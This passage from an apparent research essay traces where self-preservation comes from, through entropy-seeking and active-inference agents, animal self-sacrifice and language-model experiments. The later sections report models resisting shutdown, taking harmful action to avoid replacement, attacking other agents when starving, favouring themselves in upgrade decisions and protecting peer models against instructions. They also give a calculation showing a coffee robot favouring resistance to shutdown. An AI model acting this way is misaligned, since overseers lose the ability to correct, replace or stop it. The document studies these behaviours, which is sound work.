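Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, give their agents almost the opposite goal. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to follow as wide a variety of paths as it can. The value of a state is

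$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H_t^{\text{action}} + \beta H_t^{\text{state}}\big)\right],$$

where the first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, the second measures how unpredictable their results are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. An agent that chooses evenly among five actions has an action entropy of $\ln 5$, or 1.61. An agent that can do only one thing has an action entropy of zero.

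Death is an absorbing state in which the only possible action is to stay put, so its value is zero. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always has five actions to choose from can achieve a total value of $1.61/0.01$, or 161. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that the framework therefore implicitly includes a survival instinct.

The agents behave as if they had a drive to preserve themselves. In one simulation, a mouse has to get food without being caught by a cat. The mouse lures the cat round an obstacle, then goes for the food while the way is clear. It goes clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. Another mouse, which gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive, uses much the same strategy but goes clockwise about 90 per cent of the time. The first mouse keeps away from the cat when it has plenty of energy and takes more risks to reach the food when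 it is close to starving.

Without death, these agents would have nothing to avoid, but to avoid that absorbing state they also have to be able to tell which actions lead there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an agent that planned ahead with one that moved at random, in a world with four rooms and four sources of food. Both could die in the same way. The random agent starved before it had seen much of the world, while the planning agent stored up energy and reached all four rooms.

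Berseth and colleagues' agents could have an absorbing state and good predictions and still prefer to die. Their preference depends on how a step of life scores compared with a step of death. In Tetris, the reward for avoiding surprise is never positive, so each step of life lowers the total and death stops the losses. With a probability of 1/2 for each board and $\gamma = 0.99$, living for ever would be worth about −69, compared with 0 for dying at once. An agent rewarded for entropy would lose by dying, because entropy in these games is never negative and each step of a varied life adds to the total.

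Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that a small change to their own formula has a similarly large effect. Suppose we subtract the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy of the agent's choices, so that the agent is scored on how close those choices come to being completely random. A living agent that chooses evenly among five actions then scores $\ln 5 - \ln 5 = 0$, and so does a dead one with a single action. The best policy is to act at random whether or not there are absorbing states nearby, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid death, even though it can still predict what would kill it.

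The original version doesn't give the agent a survival drive either. A life in which the agent could only ever do one thing, with one possible result, would have a value of zero, the same as death, so the agent would be indifferent between the two. It values staying alive because of the variety this makes possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats rewards such as food as means to go on living, where living means exploring. If the unpredictability of results is weighted heavily enough, agents spend more time where their actions often fail, which can shorten their lives considerably. If the state they couldn't leave offered six choices instead of one, they would head straight for it, much like the agents in Thorstad's Dreamland.

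An active inference agent can come closer to having a survival drive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance, their active inference agent is equivalent to one that gets a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 for each step it is dead. Altman used the same sum to define an agent whose final goal is continuation. The result can't hold for every prior preference, since a robot that expects to be off will act to be off. It depends on the agent having been given a preference that treats living states alike and favours them over death.

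Mylonas and Moreno-Bote show how much depends on that choice. Their agents live on a grid of five squares by five with food in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy out of a maximum of 30, a meal restores 15, and an agent that runs out dies. An agent can tell whether a corner has food only by going there. The active inference agent likes all living states equally and gives being dead a prior preference of one in a million. But the calculation also needs a figure for the total cost of being dead for ever, and the two should agree. At a discount of 0.99, the cost that matches the preference is

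$$\frac{-\ln 10^{-6}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 1382.$$

When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set this penalty to zero, agents that chose with a fair amount of randomness came to rate being nearly dead above being well fed. In their words, such an agent is "rewarded for starving". With a penalty of 1,382, the agents lived much longer but became very cautious and saw little of the grid. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote settled on 100, which gave a mixture of survival and exploration. Agents that almost always took the best-scoring action behaved nearly the same at all three settings.

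Randomness also affected how long the agents lived. With the cost at 100, the most random active inference agents survived for an average of 539 steps and usually visited both corners. The least random ones survived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8 per cent of their time on a single food source, which is about as close to staying in a dark room as the grid allows. The maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the corners per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent that lived about as long.

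### Expecting coffee instead of survival

In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) argues that active inference could close the gap between today's robots and animals, and that robots built on it would get gradually worse when power or time ran short, rather than fail all at once. De Vries doesn't benchmark them against existing robots. The claim is also about reliability, and a reliable robot can still resist being switched off.

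De Vries says an agent should be slow to give up its prior beliefs, because that would mean "forgetting what sustained survival". This makes sense for an animal whose beliefs come from ancestors that survived, but a new robot's beliefs have not yet helped anything survive.

An active inference agent can favour staying on even if its designers give it no preference for running. That preference can be a number that designers can read and change, which does seem to be an advantage for safety, but leaving it out may not be enough. Suppose the coffee robot has no preference about whether it is running, but expects with probability 0.99 that people will get their coffee, and they get it only if the robot is running. Recharging gives a 0.95 chance of coffee and ignoring the battery gives 0.2. The scores are 0.04 and 3.19, as before, so the robot recharges. If a technician comes to switch it off,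 obeying means no coffee and scores $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6. A way of resisting that worked 95 per cent of the time would score 0.04, so the robot would favour resisting.

This is the instrumental convergence argument in different notation, with a prior preference for coffee in place of a goal. Removing the expectation of survival therefore removes only one of the robot's reasons to survive. Its designers would still have to find a way to make it accept shutdown, which is the problem Thornley and Armstrong have worked on.

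### Predictors that do not act

A more radical solution is to build something that predicts but doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is Yoshua Bengio, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world and no means of acting on it except by answering. Researchers could use it to help with science or to check other AI systems. For each action another system proposed, it would estimate the probability of harm, and people could block the action if the risk was too high.

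Such a system isn't a predictive agent in the sense used here, because it doesn't use its forecasts to choose what to do. If someone asked whether a fire would destroy the building that housed it, it could answer "97 per cent" and do nothing more. It would foresee events without preferring one outcome to another, like the artificial cortex that Hawkins imagines. As with the cortex, someone could make it part of an agent by adding a simple controller that acted on its answers.

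A subtler worry is that answers also have effects. If a respected forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. When a forecast changes what happens, several different forecasts may each come true if made, and some may be easier to get right than others. A system trained to forecast accurately could then learn to favour forecasts that lead to predictable futures, without being given a goal.

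A system that favoured predictable futures would not necessarily protect itself. Suppose a company asks its forecasting system whether it will replace the system next year. If the system forecasts that replacement is almost certain, managers start to plan for it, and its probability becomes 99 per cent. If the system forecasts that replacement is unlikely, they put the matter off, and the probability that they keep the system is 90 per cent. The expected surprisal is 0.08 bits in the first case and 0.47 bits in the second, so the system would give the forecast that leads to its replacement. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would give the forecast that leads the company to keep it, and an observer might easily mistake this for a wish to survive.

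The danger arises mainly if the system learns from events that its own forecasts have influenced. A system that learns only from old records can't change the events it is scored on. For systems that learn from new events, Armstrong has suggested hiding some forecasts from everyone, chosen at random, and scoring only those. The system then gains nothing by making a forecast that causes itself to come true, because nobody reads the forecasts that are scored. But it learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That is fine for an earthquake, but a company that wants to know what will happen after it acts on the forecast would need to ask a different question.

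## Organisms that risk or end their own lives

Whether the simulated agents protected themselves depended on what their designers built into them. Nobody designed animals, so they offer a more independent test. If persisting or predicting is enough to make something protect itself, an organism should protect itself whenever it can. If natural selection is responsible, an organism should stop protecting itself when its death would leave more copies of its genes than its survival would. Both views predict that a deer will run from a wolf, so the informative cases are the rarer ones in which an animal's death benefits its relatives or offspring.

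In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for such help spreads if

$$rb > c.$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and $b$ is the number of extra offspring its relatives have as a result. Relatedness, $r$, is roughly the chance that a relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

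Suppose an animal can die to save three full siblings, and all four could otherwise expect the same number of offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so the three lives saved count as 1.5 against the one lost, and a gene for the sacrifice spreads. Three half-siblings count as only 0.75, so the gene dies out. But if the animal is too old to breed or to help its family in any other way, its death means almost no loss of future offspring, and the gene would spread even if the sacrifice saved only one cousin.

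### Dying for relatives

A worker honeybee dies after stinging a mammal because her barbed sting lodges in its skin. *Queens stay, workers leave* points out that a queen has a smoother sting, which she can in principle use repeatedly. In some ants and termites, workers or soldiers burst open and cover an attacker with sticky fluid, but nobody has seen a queen do this. Hamilton's rule explains the difference. Workers seldom have offspring, so they give up very little by dying, whereas the colony depends on its queen for nearly all its young. A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or so males, which makes many of her workers only half-sisters, but when workers give up so little, even low relatedness is enough. A difference in prediction seems unlikely to explain the pattern, since workers have to find flowers and their way home, and so probably need to predict more than queens do.

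Sick ant pupae are a clearer example than the bee, whose death might be blamed on a badly designed sting. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) infected ant pupae with a deadly fungus and kept them either alone or with two adult workers. The infected worker pupae produced more of two chemicals on their surface, but only when adults were present. Adults respond to this scent by pulling the pupa out of its cocoon, biting it and disinfecting it, which kills the pupa before the fungus can spread. The pupae's immune genes were equally active with or without adults, so the scent is not just a by-product of fighting the infection. The pupa's signalling depends on its circumstances, as self-preservation in the strict sense must, but it leads to the pupa's death.

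Dawson and colleagues argue that selection should favour such a signal when the colony's members are closely related and the signaller has few offspring to lose. Infected queen pupae, which might have had many offspring, did not signal. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't settle it, because the queen pupae were recovering. The amount of fungus in them fell almost threefold from its peak, while in the worker pupae it kept rising. We don't yet know whether a queen pupa would signal if its infection were getting worse.

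The cells of a body are an extreme case because they all descend from one fertilised egg, so their relatedness is close to 1, and most have no descendants outside the body. Many die by programmed cell death, in which a cell's own enzymes cut up its proteins and DNA. This process removes the cells between the fingers of a human embryo, and an adult loses tens of billions of cells a day to it.

Many bacteria do something similar when a virus infects them. Left alone, the virus might burst the cell within half an hour and release a hundred or more new viruses among its neighbours. If the cell dies first, the virus can't finish copying itself. The cell was probably going to die in any case, so the cost is close to zero, and its neighbours are often its clones. (Some of these defences may only make the cell dormant.)

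Bacteria that kill themselves are also a problem for the view that ties self-preservation to self-producing bodies, because a bacterium has to rebuild itself constantly and so, on Nave's account, its survival is at stake. Nave could say that a skin cell is only part of a larger self-producing body, but that reply is less convincing for a bacterium, which can live and divide alone.

### Dying to breed

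About 5,000 animal species, or 0.5 per cent of named species, breed once and then die, according to *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026). One well-studied case is the antechinus, a small insect-eating Australian marsupial. The males have a single mating period of a few days when they are 11 months old. They often mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time, and all die within two or three weeks. Testosterone sets off an uncontrolled rise in stress hormones, their immune systems collapse, and they bleed internally.

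Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez favour competition between males as the explanation for the males' deaths. A female mates with several males, and those that put the most effort into mating father the most young. Exhaustion alone doesn't explain the deaths, since a male dies however many females he has mated with, and only castrated males survive. Females share the males' nests and home ranges, yet they can live for two years and breed twice. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez think this counts against an earlier suggestion that males put all their effort into one breeding season because they were unlikely to live to another.

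The older explanation works better for Pacific salmon, many of which face a long and dangerous journey from the sea to the streams where they spawn. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that salmon and their relatives use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves on breeding if they belong to a species that breeds once, and less than 60 per cent if they belong to one that can breed again. An example with invented numbers shows why the journey matters. Suppose a female can save enough energy to survive spawning if she produces 20 per cent fewer young. If she then has a probability $s$ of living to spawn each further time, her expected lifetime total, compared with that of a fish that spends everything at once, is

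$$0.8\,(1 + s + s^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.8}{1-s}.$$

In a population of constant size, selection favours holding back only if this is more than 1, which requires $s$ to be above 20 per cent. A long migration could easily push $s$ below that. Male chinook salmon that don't migrate sometimes survive spawning, and some males raised in hatcheries have recovered to spawn a second or third time.

The male Australian redback spider gives up his life more actively. While mating, he somersaults so that his abdomen lands on the female's fangs. Andrade found in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (1996) that males fertilised more eggs if the female ate them, and that a female was more likely to reject later suitors after eating her first mate. The New York Times (2006) reported that males that died this way had about twice as many offspring as those that survived.

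A male that is eaten also loses the chance to mate again. Andrade (2003), in *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*, found that females ate their mates in 65 per cent of matings, and that more than 80 per cent of males died without finding a female. If finding another female is as hard as finding the first, a male that survives mating has at most a 20 per cent chance of doing so. If the offspring from one mating he survives count as 1, he can expect at most 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25, compared with 2 if the female eats him. On these figures, surviving would give him more offspring only if his chance of finding another female were above 50 per cent.

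Before that point, the male does protect himself. The female has two sperm stores, which he has to fill in separate matings, so if he dies after the first he may lose half the offspring to a rival. During courtship his abdomen tightens in the middle, which helps him survive her first bites. Redback males (*Latrodectus hasselti*) can also mate with females that have not yet had their final moult, and *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* notes that they leave out the somersault when they do.

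A close relative in New Zealand, the katipo, lacks this behaviour, although the two species separated only about 100,000 years ago. In *Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*, Uludağ, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) crossed the two species and watched 104 of the hybrids' sons mate. Forty-nine somersaulted, close to the half expected if a single site on the X chromosome controlled the behaviour. The numbers are small, and the share was 56 per cent in one set of crosses and 37 per cent in the other, so the genetics may be more complicated. But nothing suggests that katipo males survive mating because they are better at predicting what will happen to them.

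### The daredevil argument

A 2022 paper in *Biology and Philosophy* used risky behaviour as an objection to the free energy principle. If the principle implies that organisms are built to preserve themselves, it has to explain why some of them seek danger. The paper mentions mantises and exploding ants but concentrates on "daredevils", people who copy dangerous stunts from social media or do acrobatics on balcony railings, with no training and no obvious biological reason. Because this behaviour is new to them and unusual for humans, it is hard to attribute to an expectation that the whole species inherits. A defender also can't dismiss daredevils as exceptions if, as *A preposterous principle?* holds, the principle is not suited to piecemeal application.

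Friston's answer to the dark room problem would work here too, since someone whose model predicts thrills could find a quiet afternoon surprising. But Sun and Firestone objected that this kind of answer could explain anything, and the paper looks for more specific ones.

It first suggests that daredevils have faulty expectations. A video shows the excitement of a stunt but gives little idea of how it feels in the body, so viewers may underestimate the risk. Curiosity could also be responsible. A motorcyclist who wonders whether he can jump a canyon could ask a physicist to calculate it, but he can only find out whether he himself can do it by jumping. Finally, some people may need stronger stimulation because their brains respond weakly to dopamine or produce too little of it. When a stunt becomes less exciting than they expected, they can either stop expecting excitement or make the stunt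 more dangerous.

These explanations make different predictions. If daredevils underestimate the risk, accurate information should put many of them off. If they are curious, they should lose interest once they have succeeded. If they lack dopamine, measurements of it should help to predict who will go on to greater dangers. But the explanations become hard to test if a defender can switch between them to fit each case, using faulty expectations for people who misjudge the danger, curiosity for those who understand it and try the stunt once, and dopamine for those who can't stop. The paper offers its suggestions only as starting points, and researchers could test them by saying beforehand which applied to whom.

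### A whole life or a whole colony

For the salmon and the antechinus, a defender of the free energy principle has a better reply. The animal's model might cover its entire life cycle, including its death. Friston, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*, provide the mathematics, though they were not replying to the daredevil argument. They score a whole life by its action,

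$$A = -\ln p(\text{path} \mid \text{kind}),$$

which is the surprisal of an animal's path through life, given the kind of animal it is. Its genes, together with its starting conditions, determine which paths are typical. Friston and colleagues say that keeping the body stable is "only one aspect" of a successful path, which also has to reach opportunities to reproduce.

On this account, a salmon that dies after spawning is still following its typical path. If 99 per cent of male antechinuses die after the mating season, a castrated male that lives on is the surprising animal.

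This is consistent, but the figure of 99 per cent comes from watching antechinuses die, so it doesn't explain why they die. The score also doesn't explain why redback males somersault and katipo males don't, since each does what is typical of its kind. To get from typical paths to natural selection, Friston and colleagues assume that a kind of animal is common in proportion to how probable its members' paths through life are. They say they have not examined when this holds. The assumption seems doubtful in general, because an animal can live a very predictable life and still leave no offspring, like the animals that expected to go into the river and drowned there.

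The other reply is that what persists is a larger unit than the individual. *A Multi-scale View of the Emergent Complexity of Life* applies the principle at every level from single cells to societies, so a worker ant that dies for its colony resembles a skin cell that dies for its body. This is a natural way to think about ants, but antechinuses have no colonies, so the defender has to say that their lineage persists instead. For a deer that runs from a wolf, the defender can go back to the individual. No death can count against the theory if its defender chooses the unit after seeing which organism died.

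Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that redescribing a system as minimising free energy doesn't show how it keeps itself going. His example is the Watt governor, a set of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed without performing any Bayesian inference. Treating an animal that dies as part of a life cycle or a colony works well as a redescription, but to explain the death, a defender of the free energy principle has to commit to a particular model and a particular unit, such as the animal or the colony.

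That may be possible, since Friston and colleagues suggest treating different scoring functions as rival hypotheses. But a function that predicted the redback's somersault would probably have to include the dangers of searching for a mate and the extra offspring that come from being eaten, both of which are in Andrade's calculation.

The colony reply could also be tested, because Friston and colleagues group individuals by how they influence one another, whether or not they are related. They say that one population might include anything "from macromolecules to marmosets". Suppose two populations of ants had lived for many generations in colonies where the workers influenced one another in the same ways, but the workers were sisters in one population and unrelated in the other. Hamilton's rule predicts that sick pupae would signal for their own destruction only in the population of sisters.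 If mutual influence makes the colony the unit that persists, sick pupae should do so in both populations. I think Hamilton's prediction is more likely to be right, but a defender of the colony reply who accepted this test would at least be making a prediction.

Evolutionary explanations can also be too flexible. When an animal sacrifices itself, a biologist can usually think of some relative that might have benefited, and when one explanation of the antechinus failed, biologists already had another. But biologists can measure relatedness and reproductive losses and gains separately from the sacrifice these are supposed to explain. If Andrade had found that most male redbacks easily reach a second female, that would have been strong evidence against her explanation.

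### When people value something more than survival

Humans also die for others, including people they aren't related to. Hamilton's rule can explain why a parent would die to save several children, but it doesn't directly explain why a firefighter would die for a stranger. Perhaps selection favoured courage and loyalty when most people lived among relatives and allies, and these motives now extend to strangers, though this is hard to test.

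The instrumental view easily explains such cases. The goal of saving a child gives a rescuer in a burning house a reason to avoid falling beams, and also a reason to stay if she can get the child out only by staying too long to escape herself. But if survival were only a means for her, she would feel no reluctance to stay in that situation. People who risk their lives are usually afraid, which suggests that they also have a survival drive, outweighed by something they value more. A coffee robot could destroy itself making a last delivery without any such conflict.

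Whether the instrumental view applies to the redback is less clear. We could correctly predict that the male will somersault if we assumed his goal was to have as many offspring as possible, but the somersault looks more like an inherited response to an adult female than a plan that works only if she eats him. Uludağ and colleagues note that redback males also somersault when they mate with katipo females, which nobody has seen eat them.

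Suicide differs from sacrifice, and it is wrong to treat it simply as a choice of other values over life. It often involves mental illness, severe pain or a feeling of being trapped, and the worst of a crisis often passes. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. These deaths show that people who can foresee their own death don't always avoid it, and that even a drive shaped by natural selection can fail. On the instrumental view, someone who expects nothing good from the future will see no reason to go on. But people in despair often judge the future poorly, and treatment and support can change both what they expect and how their lives go.

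## What language models show about where self-preservation comes from

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. For most of its training, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a passage, and the training process adjusts it to make the actual next word more probable. This reduces its average surprisal over an enormous amount of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for the behavior they want. They can also connect it to tools, so that its text has effects in the world. A language model has no metabolism and no ancestors that struggled to survive, so if it protects itself, the usual biological explanations don't apply directly.

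In tests, some models have acted against being shut down, as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports. There are at least four explanations, and they make different predictions:

- **Survival as a means.** A model that stops can't finish its task. The behaviour should vanish when the task no longer depends on the model's continuing.
- **Imitation.** People usually try to survive, and so do many of the robots in their stories. The behaviour should follow the role that the model is playing.
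- **Selection during training.** Rewards strengthened the behaviour, or something that produces it. It should follow what developers rewarded, even where it no longer serves a purpose. (This selection works on the habits of one model, unlike the competition between AI systems that Hendrycks describes.)
- **Self-evidencing.** The model does what it expects a system like itself to do. The behaviour should change when those expectations change.

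### Agents that could starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents compete for food. Each agent could see only its immediate surroundings on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reaching a food source provided 50. An agent could also share energy with a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. It died when its energy ran out. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but gave them no goal.

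When food was plentiful, the agents gathered it efficiently. In a trial that used only GPT-4o-mini, they also reproduced without being told to, and the population grew exponentially. In runs of 1,000 steps with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o often shared and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini often tried to reproduce and shared little.

Masumori and Ikegami then made survival difficult. In one experiment, they put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated this with an extra sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The way there was either safe or blocked by poison, and the researchers warned the agents that stepping on the poison would soon kill them.

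| Model | Attacked when starving | Attacked when starving in a "game" | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
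| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of the standard starvation trials, although this brought its own death closer. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared, and it walked into the poison when told to. These results don't fit the conclusion that every model has some kind of survival instinct, unless "survival" includes helping others survive.

The samples also seem very small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six in the standard version and once out of six in the game. If the version made no difference, six attacks in twelve trials would still split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. The fall in obedience when poison was present is more convincing, because three models went from obeying six times out of six to two out of six.

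A test for a survival drive needs a situation where surviving serves no other goal, and the poison experiment comes close. If the only way to the treasure is through poison, an agent whose only goal is the treasure gains nothing by holding back. GPT-4o usually held back, but it may have been looking for another route, or have predicted that it would die before reaching the treasure. The models that always entered the poison advanced only about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they may well have died on the way.

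The model could be imitating human writing when it acts cautiously, without having a drive of its own to survive. The instructions mention dying, killing and reproducing. They also list an agent's parent and descendants, and include a request for its thoughts and feelings. A human writer continuing such a text would probably describe a creature that wants to live. One agent announced an attack with the words "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack", but the instructions still mentioned dying.

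The effect of the game is harder to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's restraint in the game means its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But people kill more readily in games than in life, so a model that simply copied human players should have attacked more. If the difference is real, it at least suggests that the motive depends on how the model understands its situation, since the extra sentence changed neither the rules nor the food supply.

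### Unfinished work

In the Sugarscape experiments, it is hard to tell whether a model wants to survive or is playing a role. Tests with an ordinary task make it easier to check whether a model tries to survive as a means of completing the task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind, examines one such test, devised by Palisade Research. A model works through maths problems and then learns that asking for the next one will trigger its shutdown, which would prevent it from handing in its answers.

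The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no advance warning, the model went straight on to the next problem, which led to its shutdown, in 7 per cent of runs. When they told it beforehand that it must accept a shutdown, the figure rose to 84 per cent. It rose to 100 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over the maths, and stayed there even when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that last version is probably below 0.3 per cent.

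OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearer instructions. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, as one would expect if they resisted shutdown only to finish the task.

The 7 per cent figure also overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted anything except going straight on as a failure, including an attempt to save work. In a third of these failures, the model's output raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared the model's situation to being in an escape room and hearing a voice announce that taking the key will end the game.

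Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not end it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own. They concluded that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, if the models have one.

A reader objected online that this *is* instrumental convergence, because the model infers that staying on would help it finish but gives more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers agreed that the model reasons this way about a particular task, but said this differs from a general tendency to preserve itself in every setting. The reader replied that the difference matters little, because a model could work out again that survival is useful each time someone gave it a new goal. The researcher answered that if people supply the goals, they can also supply a rule that shutdown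 comes first. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such rules will keep working as models pursue longer tasks.

In an Anthropic experiment, most models took harmful action to avoid being replaced, even when they had no explicit goal and were told that their replacement had the same priorities. This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. On Bostrom's account, a successor with the same goal should serve that goal just as well. Some models distrusted the description of the successor, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist, but others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

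The reasons models give for resisting shutdown don't settle where the resistance comes from. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which adds shutdown requests to recordings of agents at work, lists prioritizing the task among the reasons agents state for not complying. But a model that learned to resist from human writing could also have learned from that writing to give a respectable reason.

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* takes the sceptical side. It points out that in a case the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton presented as evidence that a chatbot wanted to survive, the experimenters had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. Hinton answered the magazine with the instrumental convergence argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't pursue their goals that way, since someone fetching you a coffee doesn't first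 try to make sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks that fluent language creates the illusion of a survival instinct, because nobody imagines that a video generator is afraid of being switched off.

Mitchell is right that having a goal needn't lead to an unlimited struggle for survival, but it can still lead to some caution. A person going to get coffee looks before crossing the road. A video generator is a poor comparison because it doesn't carry out a plan that a shutdown could interrupt.

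Di Paolo told *Quanta* that nothing is at stake for a chatbot and that an agent that really cared about existing wouldn't treat survival as a subgoal. Like Nave's account, his view doesn't predict which machines will resist shutdown. Mitchell herself warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

Bengio takes the opposite view from the sceptics, which is part of his case for Scientist AI.

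### One model in two roles

If a model's self-preservation comes from the role it is playing, giving it another role should change what it protects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested this with 23 models and 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades. In each decision, the new system scored slightly better on average than the old one. Each model judged whether the company should switch, first in the role of the old system and then, with the same scores, in the role of the new one.

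The researchers counted how often a model recommended both keeping the old system when it played the old system and replacing the old system when it played the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would recommend the other system in both roles just as often, which the researchers found to be extremely rare.

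The models usually justified their choice by pointing to the drawbacks of switching. They warned of risks nobody had mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same risks when they played the new one.

The same trained network played both roles, so it can't have been protecting its own software. It favoured whichever system the researchers had told it that it was. A barrister similarly argues for whichever side hires her, and we don't infer that she fears for her client's money as if it were her own.

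Migliarini and colleagues disagree with this reading, because the answers given in the new system's role agreed more closely with those of a neutral judge. They think the inconsistency comes mainly from a bias against replacement in the answers given in the old system's role. However, they also report that the neutral judge often chose the old system when the difference in scores was small. In those cases, the bias seems to be in the answers given in the new system's role.

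The results also depended on whether the new system was presented as a continuation of the old one. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 favoured itself in 76.6 per cent of cases. This fell to 67.9 per cent when the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and rose to 81.4 per cent when they mentioned a competitor. The rate for a version that reasons at length before answering fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent when the successor was described as its continuation, but this rate varied so much between runs that the drop could be largely noise.

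In another test, which used real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent of the time and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent. These models seem to favour a pattern or a model family rather than one particular machine.

We would expect these results from either imitation or self-evidencing, because the role a model plays is also how it predicts it will behave. Only imitation also explains where those predictions come from.

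### Teaching a model to value itself

Developers can deliberately train such expectations into a model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to copy examples, in this case written answers to single questions. In one set of answers, the model was asked whether it was alive. It said that it wasn't alive biologically, then explained why its continued operation mattered. In another set, the model recommended that it be kept running for practical reasons, such as unfinished work, without mentioning any personal stake.

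The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios, in conversations of up to eight turns. The models trained on answers with a personal stake showed the most self-preservation. In one example that scored 8 out of 10, the model argued openly for its own survival but did not refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

Copying is therefore enough to produce some self-preserving behavior, at least in conversation, even in situations that weren't in the examples. The training may have changed what the model expects of itself, as a supporter of self-evidencing could argue, but the expectation that it should continue came from the people who wrote the answers.

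In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well helped to reduce misbehaviour. The finding concerns misbehaviour in general, so it is only indirect evidence about self-preservation, but it is what we would expect if models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AIs.

Selection during training probably also matters. Migliarini and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score to its safety training. In the test with real product names, it agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse results than its own. If its training is responsible, developers may have made it too willing to be replaced, rather than neutral. No animal lineage could survive long if its members gave way so easily, but people will copy a model they like however readily it agrees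 to be replaced.

### Protecting other agents

A model that protects itself only to complete its task has no obvious reason to protect another model. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models they tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown, against their instructions. The researchers had told them about past dealings with the other model but had not asked them to protect it. The models protected cooperative partners more, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but protected uncooperative ones too. They also protected themselves more when a partner was present.

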